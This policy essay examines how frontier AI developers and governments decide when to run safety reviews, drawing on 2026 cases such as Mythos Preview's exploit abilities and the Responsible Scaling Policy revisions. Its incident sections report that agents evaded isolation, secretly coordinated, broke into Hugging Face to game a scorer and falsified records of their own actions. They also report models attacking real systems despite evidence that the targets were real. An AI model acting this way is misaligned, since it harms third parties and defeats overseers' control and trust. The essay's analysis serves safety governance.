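Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a frontier model whose abilities surprised people outside its developer. Its largest gain was in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to do something the owner has forbidden. In one of Anthropic's tests, it succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

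Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which had an interest in the model looking impressive, but an outside analysis supports their claim about exploits. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after the launch, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked internet tool, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

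Anthropic foresaw some of this. Signs of unusual general ability during training had prompted its 24-hour check. The company also tracks an index of hundreds of benchmarks, which rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast before Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on when the analysts judged that the trend changed. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model presents the leap in cyber ability as a finding from tests. Anthropic attributes the leap to the model's skill in coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further, stating that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks.

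Outsiders who followed the trend in AI cyber capabilities could also have expected a strong model, though perhaps not this strong. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete reliably by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

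The leap was harder to measure because the available tests were too easy. Mythos Preview solved every problem that Anthropic gave it from one standard set of hacking challenges, so its score could not show how far its ability exceeded them. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough at the time of release. Benchmarks that showed the size of the leap appeared over the following weeks, after Anthropic had decided how to release the model.

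The limited release gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model from the public. Under the policy, it assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that the catastrophic risks remained low. It dealt with cybersecurity separately.

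DeepLearning.AI saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, and compared it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. Epoch AI's later findings make Mythos Preview hard to dismiss in the same way. For someone designing safety requirements, it matters more that the finding with the greatest effect on the release came from outside the policy's list of thresholds. A gate that considered only those thresholds would have allowed the model's general release.

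### Progress from one model to the next

Some of the steepest improvements of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), frontier models scored under 1%. By November the results looked very different:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
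| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | No result |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | No result |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that ARC Prize verified the 100% score. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Only the standard column allows a comparison over time. Its best score rose from under 1% to 79% in about eight months.

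These scores don't prove that the ability appeared suddenly while one model was training. They come from different models, with other releases in between, and developers may have changed the size, the data and the post-training each time. The two endpoints would look the same whether ability grew gradually over several training runs or jumped in one of them. Telling these apart would require testing many snapshots from a single run, as Baherwani and colleagues did with much smaller models.

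There is some evidence of this kind for Mythos Preview. AISI tested a newer snapshot after its first evaluation, and full completions of The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten. The newer snapshot also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, three times in ten, which the earlier one had never finished. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck in either comparison. But Epoch AI found the April version much stronger than an early one, which had been close to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend and the April version about seven, so the two versions of Mythos Preview were roughly four months of normal progress apart. That doesn't show whether the change between them was gradual.

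A reviewer may not need to know whether a capability appeared suddenly or gradually. Someone who sees only finished models will see a jump whenever a lot has changed since the last review, whether the change took an afternoon or half a year. How often to review and how much margin to leave are part of choosing review triggers.

### Gains made after training

A model can also become more capable after its training has ended. A change of test setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. In the standard setups, only Mythos Preview achieved full control. Another model then did so for two of the flaws when it ran inside a company's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

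The 50-step example helps explain why such additions can have a large effect. The first model gets each step right 90% of the time and almost never completes the task. Suppose a tool detects each failed step and lets the model try it once more. If the second try also has a 90% chance of success, both tries fail only 1% of the time. The model's success rate on the whole task then rises from 0.5% to 61% without further training. A real model often repeats its mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

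Longer reasoning has a similar effect. AISI measures its trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. It chose the low limit so that it could compare models over time, and warns that the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle. In the network exercises, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

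A test result therefore applies to a model with particular tools, prompts and token budget. A reviewer who has tested a model with 2.5 million tokens doesn't know what an attacker could do with forty times as many. The switchbacks in MLTRL would catch a new tool that the developer adds to its own product, but would miss a better prompt or scaffold that a customer writes, because the developer may never hear of it. The developer therefore has to allow for some of these gains before release.

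### How much warning and margin can absorb

Defenders of staged reviews can reply that the reviews can work without predicting every jump, as long as the warning comes early enough and the margin is wide enough that a model can't go from harmless to dangerous between two reviews. A developer could test the model on easier versions of a dangerous task and tighten its safeguards when the model begins to pass them.

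The evidence for this is fairly good where testers already know what to look for. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it averaged 16 steps, a warning sign that its completion score of zero did not reflect. The work with hints shows that researchers can sometimes use such partial success to make a numerical forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that developers may get an earlier warning by monitoring a model's internal mechanisms when these form before the behaviour appears, though Howe's false alarms show the need for care.

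Epoch AI's estimates also give a rough idea of how wide a margin would have to be. Suppose a developer tightened its safeguards once a model was within three months of expected progress of a dangerous level of cyber ability. A model that arrived seven months ahead of the trend, like Mythos Preview, could reach that level before any earlier model had triggered the tighter safeguards. A 12-month margin would have been wide enough on the central estimate, though not at the top of the 90% interval. GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead, so the wider margin would have covered it easily. This supports the claim that margins can cover most jumps, but the evidence comes from only two models in one field. A 12-month margin would also require the developer to restrict some models that turn out to be harmless.

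Once a model solves nearly everything on a test, as Mythos Preview did on the older hacking challenges, the next model can be far stronger with no visible change in the score, so developers need harder tests ready beforehand. The most direct tests are "uplift" studies, in which people attempt harmful tasks with and without a model's help. A large study can take months, while new models appear from week to week, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes using results from older models to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. That might save time for ordinary upgrades, but the estimate would be least reliable for a model that differs sharply from earlier ones, which is when a reviewer would most need it.

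Early warning tests also can't cover an ability that nobody has thought of. Cyber ability was easy in this respect because AISI had been testing for it since 2023. For anything less obvious, developers depend on people noticing odd results in general testing and early use, and on having a way to respond.

Anthropic's response to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair their software before the public could use the model. By 22 May 2026, the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and were finding them faster than they could check and fix them. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar strength to be widely available within six to 12 months, so the delay was useful but short. The delay also depended on Anthropic choosing to do more than its policy required. A scheme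 of gates could reduce this reliance on a company's choice by giving reviewers the power to restrict a release over any serious finding, including one that no threshold covers.

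## Choosing what triggers a safety review

Even a reviewer with the power to restrict a release needs something to trigger a review. A spacecraft project moves through its phases once, in order, which gives it natural points for review. But a frontier model keeps changing, even after release, so somebody has to decide which changes require a review.

### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
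|---|---|---|---|
| Development stage, such as the start of internal use | Every model at a known point, whatever its test scores | Gains in the middle of a stage | Call internal use "testing" |
| Effective compute | Large training runs, before anyone knows what they will produce | Gains from tools and longer reasoning; small models trained on a larger model's outputs | Choose a flattering baseline or set of tests |
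| Measured capability | The dangerous ability itself, however the model acquired it | Abilities that nobody listed | Test half-heartedly, or argue about what counts as crossing the line |
| Elapsed time | Small gains that add up | Anything that happens quickly | Release a model just after a review |
| Wider access | New users and new chances of misuse | Harm inside the company | Add partners a few at a time, or call a release a preview |
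| Change to a released system | New tools, new data, weaker safeguards | Changes that customers make | Split one large change into many small ones |

Effective compute adjusts training computation for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a fourfold rise as the improvement on relevant tasks that the company would get by training the earlier model with four times the computation. A developer could reach that by doubling the computation and finding an algorithm twice as efficient. The measure is useful because a team can monitor it during training, but it is an estimate, and Anthropic called the method an open research question. The company planned to calculate it from a weighted mix of data in subjects such as coding and science. A team that gave more weight to a subject in which the model had barely improved would get a lower figure and a later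 review.

Measured capability is the trigger most closely tied to the hazard, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy change log that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions make a model look weaker than it is, so they can keep it below a threshold even when nobody intends to cheat.

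A trigger that compares each version only with the one before can miss a large change that is split into small ones. For example, ten updates that each increase effective compute by 15% add up to a fourfold rise, though none looks large on its own. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy avoided this problem by comparing a model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment.

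Stages are probably the best basis for triggering reviews, because a developer can't easily hide that outsiders have started using a model, and the review is due even if early tests found nothing. Compute and capability triggers can cover the long stretches between stages. A time limit catches slow changes that add up without setting off any of these triggers.

### How Anthropic's safety levels worked

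Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The original idea was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further.

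By version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in May 2025, the process began with a quick comparison between a model and the last one assessed. The model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable", which meant either at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Anthropic used elapsed time for those improvements because it had no way to measure them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

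In the full assessment, Anthropic had to identify how someone might misuse the model, test for the abilities this would take, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring those abilities out, and forecast how much they might improve before the next round. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The burden was therefore on proving safety rather than danger, as the Columbia investigators had wanted.

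A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed the ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place, it had to use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model. It also had to pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until the required security was ready.

The commitments had some effect. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. But it had trouble with the timetable in the first year, when it completed one set of evaluations three days late. It concluded that assessing models every three months had made teams rush, so it extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

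### Spacing the reviews and setting the margin

Suppose a new model will reach 100 times the effective compute of the last reviewed model. Under Anthropic's fourfold interval, reviews would come due at 4×, 16× and 64×. The next would not come due until 256×, so effective compute would grow by another 56% after the 64× review. A scheme that relied on compute alone would therefore never test the finished model, which is a good reason to require a separate review before internal use.

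Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 200× effective compute. The margin is the factor by which effective compute can still grow before the model reaches that point.

| Review at | Margin | Next review at | Could the model become dangerous first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 50× | 16× | No |
| 16× | 12.5× | 64× | No |
| 64× | 3.1× | 256× | Yes |

The margin has to exceed the largest gain possible between two reviews, which here is fourfold. At 64×, the margin is only 3.1×, so the developer must strengthen its safeguards, bring the next review forward or limit the run. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could set such a limit, restricting further training to less than a fourfold rise if a model was only just below a threshold. If the developer in the example commits to stopping at 100×, the remaining gain is only 1.6×, and the 3.1× margin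 seems to be enough.

It isn't enough once post-training and tools come into the calculation. Suppose these make the finished system perform as if the developer had used three times the computation. The 100× model then performs like a 300× model, well past the dangerous point. The developer's estimate of that point may also be too optimistic. The full condition is:

safety margin > rise in compute × gain from post-training and tools × possible error in the estimate

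The margin must exceed 18× to cover a fourfold rise, a threefold gain and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The model passes at 4×, but at 16× its margin is only 12.5×, so the developer has to add safeguards there. That is a heavy burden for a danger that first appears at 200×, and a developer with better forecasts could wait longer.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. With a review at every fourfold rise, this left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise one. That assessment is fair, but a margin is still needed even if nobody can calculate it well.

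Anthropic aimed to finish each review within about a month. Suppose the training run lasts 100 days at a constant rate, each review takes 30 days, and training continues during reviews.

| Snapshot tested | Result arrives | Model by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4×, on day 4 | Day 34 | 34× |
| 16×, on day 16 | Day 46 | 46× |
| 64×, on day 64 | Day 94 | 94× |

The review of the previous model now has to remain valid until day 34, when the new one is at 34×. Even before allowing for tools, the margin would have to exceed 34× rather than 4×. The developer could instead pause training at each trigger, but three one-month pauses would nearly double the run's length. It is more practical to run short automated tests at each trigger and pause only if they find something. Short tests miss more, as Anthropic found with its 24-hour check on Mythos Preview.

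Developers have chosen different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which would mean six interim reviews on the way to 100×. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase, which would mean two reviews over the same range. A developer that reviews more often needs a smaller margin, but only if its team can do each review properly. No interval is enough by itself to guard against an ability that appears abruptly.

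### Why Anthropic gave up binding levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this system. Anthropic still lists capability thresholds, but for each one it now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security against some of the most capable state hackers, which Anthropic does not promise to achieve alone.

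Two new kinds of document accompany the thresholds. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Competition was Anthropic's main reason for the change. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its future requirements, citing a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, as "currently not possible". It had expected governments to help by this stage, but they had moved slowly, and US policy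 had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic found its thresholds for stricter safeguards much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

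Williams and Freund add that binding levels gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. This weakness affects any capability trigger with burdensome consequences, especially if the developer runs the tests.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3 was negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alerted outsiders that something was seriously wrong, in a way that a critical paragraph in a Risk Report would not. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they describe as "grading its own homework".

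Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. Earlier versions had a clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the pause had always been conditional. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place. They also value the Risk Reports for covering some internal models, and would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would break.

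The argument for honesty is convincing, but it doesn't restore what Anthropic gave up. In aerospace terms, a Risk Report is closer to a readiness assessment than to a gate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether Anthropic's plans are acceptable, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances. In most cases, though, no preset criterion requires them to refuse. The main exception is when Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

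### The policy after version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, uses elapsed time as its main trigger for a review and adds two others. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the model can already be in use during that time.

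A calendar trigger becomes weaker if progress speeds up. In an example Anthropic uses to explain one of its thresholds, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, from a threefold increase in computation and a threefold gain in efficiency. At that rate, effective compute triples in the six months between reports. If the pace of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold between reports. The safety margin would have to triple when the risks were hardest to judge. A compute trigger adjusts automatically, because reviews come sooner when effective compute grows faster.

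Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. The July revision specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also means that a model could be doing most of the company's research without triggering the strictest review.

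Version 3.0 also omitted cyberattacks. Version 2.2 set no threshold for them, but it listed them as an ability to keep assessing and mentioned phased release as a possible response. Anthropic dropped the reference on the same day that Mythos Preview entered internal use, but then still chose a phased release for the model.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. This combines capability with stage sensibly, because more dangerous models need safeguards earlier. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release, some powerful agents that it uses only internally,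 and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model.

OpenAI's Astra has since become the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) uses "Critical Capability Levels". The company runs early warning tests and sets an "alert threshold" below each level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach the level between two rounds of testing. This is the margin rule from the worked example, but the framework doesn't give a number for the margin. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For the levels that concern AI research, it has extended this review to large-scale internal use.

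The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Anyone with the training records can check the number. But as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk.

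The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and must justify. These can be based on time, training compute, development stage, user access, computation used in answering, or the tools and permissions a model has. This is more flexible than Anthropic's fourfold rule, but two developers could choose very different intervals and both comply.

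Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a contract or law that refers to any company's framework should name the version. Otherwise a developer could change what triggers a review by updating its framework.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States has instead chosen a trigger that the public cannot see. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

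The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The review therefore comes before a limited release as well as a general one. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

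Even so, the review would often come after internal use had begun. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, but the company released it to partners in April, so a 30-day window before that release could not have opened before 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that when officials presented the finished framework to companies early that month, they also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results because its tools and safeguards are in place, but it leaves the early internal stage without a government check.

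The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

Keeping the limit secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below it, but also makes planning difficult. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to be covered. Five weeks later, one of Axios' sources said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US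 government should answer* suggests a public screen based on compute or capability alongside the classified tests. That seems the better design, since developers need to know when a review is due, but not the test questions.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that this leaves out leading Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered those anyway. A greater weakness for safety is that an American developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which it could not undo if the model proved dangerous. Exclusion also worries smaller and open-source labs, which fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook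 private* (2026).

Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The think tank, a frequent opponent of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials can make such decisions in secret, without published standards or a clear way to challenge them in court.

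The events support at least part of this argument. A developer that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had not published the framework by 13 October, so the public still can't check what the request involves.

Another weakness is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision, much as NASA officials do after hearing from an independent board.

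### When a released model changes

None of these triggers helps much if it applies only to new models. Switching from Fable 5 to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, doesn't change effective compute, so a compute trigger would not require a review despite the difference in hazard.

Under the EU Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier risk assessment must update the assessment before making the change available. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is looser. The company says it will either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or track noteworthy changes and generally report them in the next one. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Even so, a weakened safeguard could be in place for months before outsiders learned of it.

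The strictest switchbacks in MLTRL would be impractical for weekly updates, so a developer could instead list in advance the changes that always require a review:

- further training that could affect a listed ability
- a tool that lets the model act on something new
- a much larger limit on how long the model can reason
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard
- access for a new group of users

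For everything else, quick automated tests would be enough, provided the developer compares the results with those from the last version that had a full review. Even a required review needn't repeat every check. For instance, if a company gives its customer service agent a new payment tool, the reviewers should test for fraud again but probably don't need to repeat the tests for biological weapons.

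When a customer writes a better scaffold or someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer may learn of it only through an incident. Serious incidents should therefore trigger a review too, but reviewers can act only on incidents that are reported to them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The final version of the American framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios, even though companies received it only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

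## Setting checks for testing and internal use

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a scheme whose serious checks began at release would not have covered that model.

Under classic readiness scales, requirements are light at the early stages because an immature device in a laboratory can hurt few people. Usually only one exists, it stays on the bench, and the engineers beside it can cut the power. A leak in the drone's cooler may burn a technician at TRL 4, but could bring the drone down on a house at TRL 9. Light checks also let engineers change a design easily while they are still learning about it, which is why MLTRL requires so little at its first levels. Some early work, such as firing a rocket engine, is dangerous, but engineers can clear the area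 around the test stand.

Distance from the public gives less protection when a model can act on a network. Developers run thousands of copies at once, often for hours, and nobody watches most of them. When developers test for dangerous abilities, they also switch off safeguards to see what the model can do without them, so the version under test can be more dangerous than the one released to the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that a capable agent can be a threat even where it has no access to sensitive information, though an exercise with only fictional targets may look low-risk.

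### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models as agents, meaning copies of a model that work with tools. Many of these agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to do both through a shared service that supplied them with software, and used that service as a message board.

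OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board during a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity then took the service down on 4 July. The security team repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, although the leaders of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

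Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers, and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

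OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

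Impossible tasks contributed a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack was pointless because the agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

The investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say the text notes any important removals. But their investigation did not cover the events in training, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

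OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An alert is also not enough by itself, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

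### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems. A wider search in August found a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The disclosures came between July and September 2026, but some of the incidents had happened months earlier.

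All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
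| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped |

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the replays.

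In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the rate is still too high to count a model's own judgement as a containment measure.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

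Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it isn't enough on its own. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in outside testers' environments, and plans to review how it agrees on scope and isolation with those testers.

### The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview

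Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 addressed the next stage, when a model starts work inside the company. During the check, Anthropic gave only a small testing group access to the first usable version and kept it out of internal tools in which it could act by itself, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic mainly worried that a misaligned model might damage the company's systems.

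Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) then ran roughly a dozen sets of tests in parallel. Anthropic names these in the system card:

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the usual automated audit | Deception and other bad behaviour in staged scenarios |
| The same audit, with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
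| Tasks that require evading safeguards | Whether the model could do something forbidden without a monitor noticing |
| Checks for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance | Hidden dangerous abilities |
| Problems to solve without writing out any steps | How much the model could plan where nobody can read it |
| A replay of a week of real requests to internal coding agents | How the model would handle the company's actual work |
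| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Cheating and other warning signs |
| Attempts by security specialists to misuse it | Willingness to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys |

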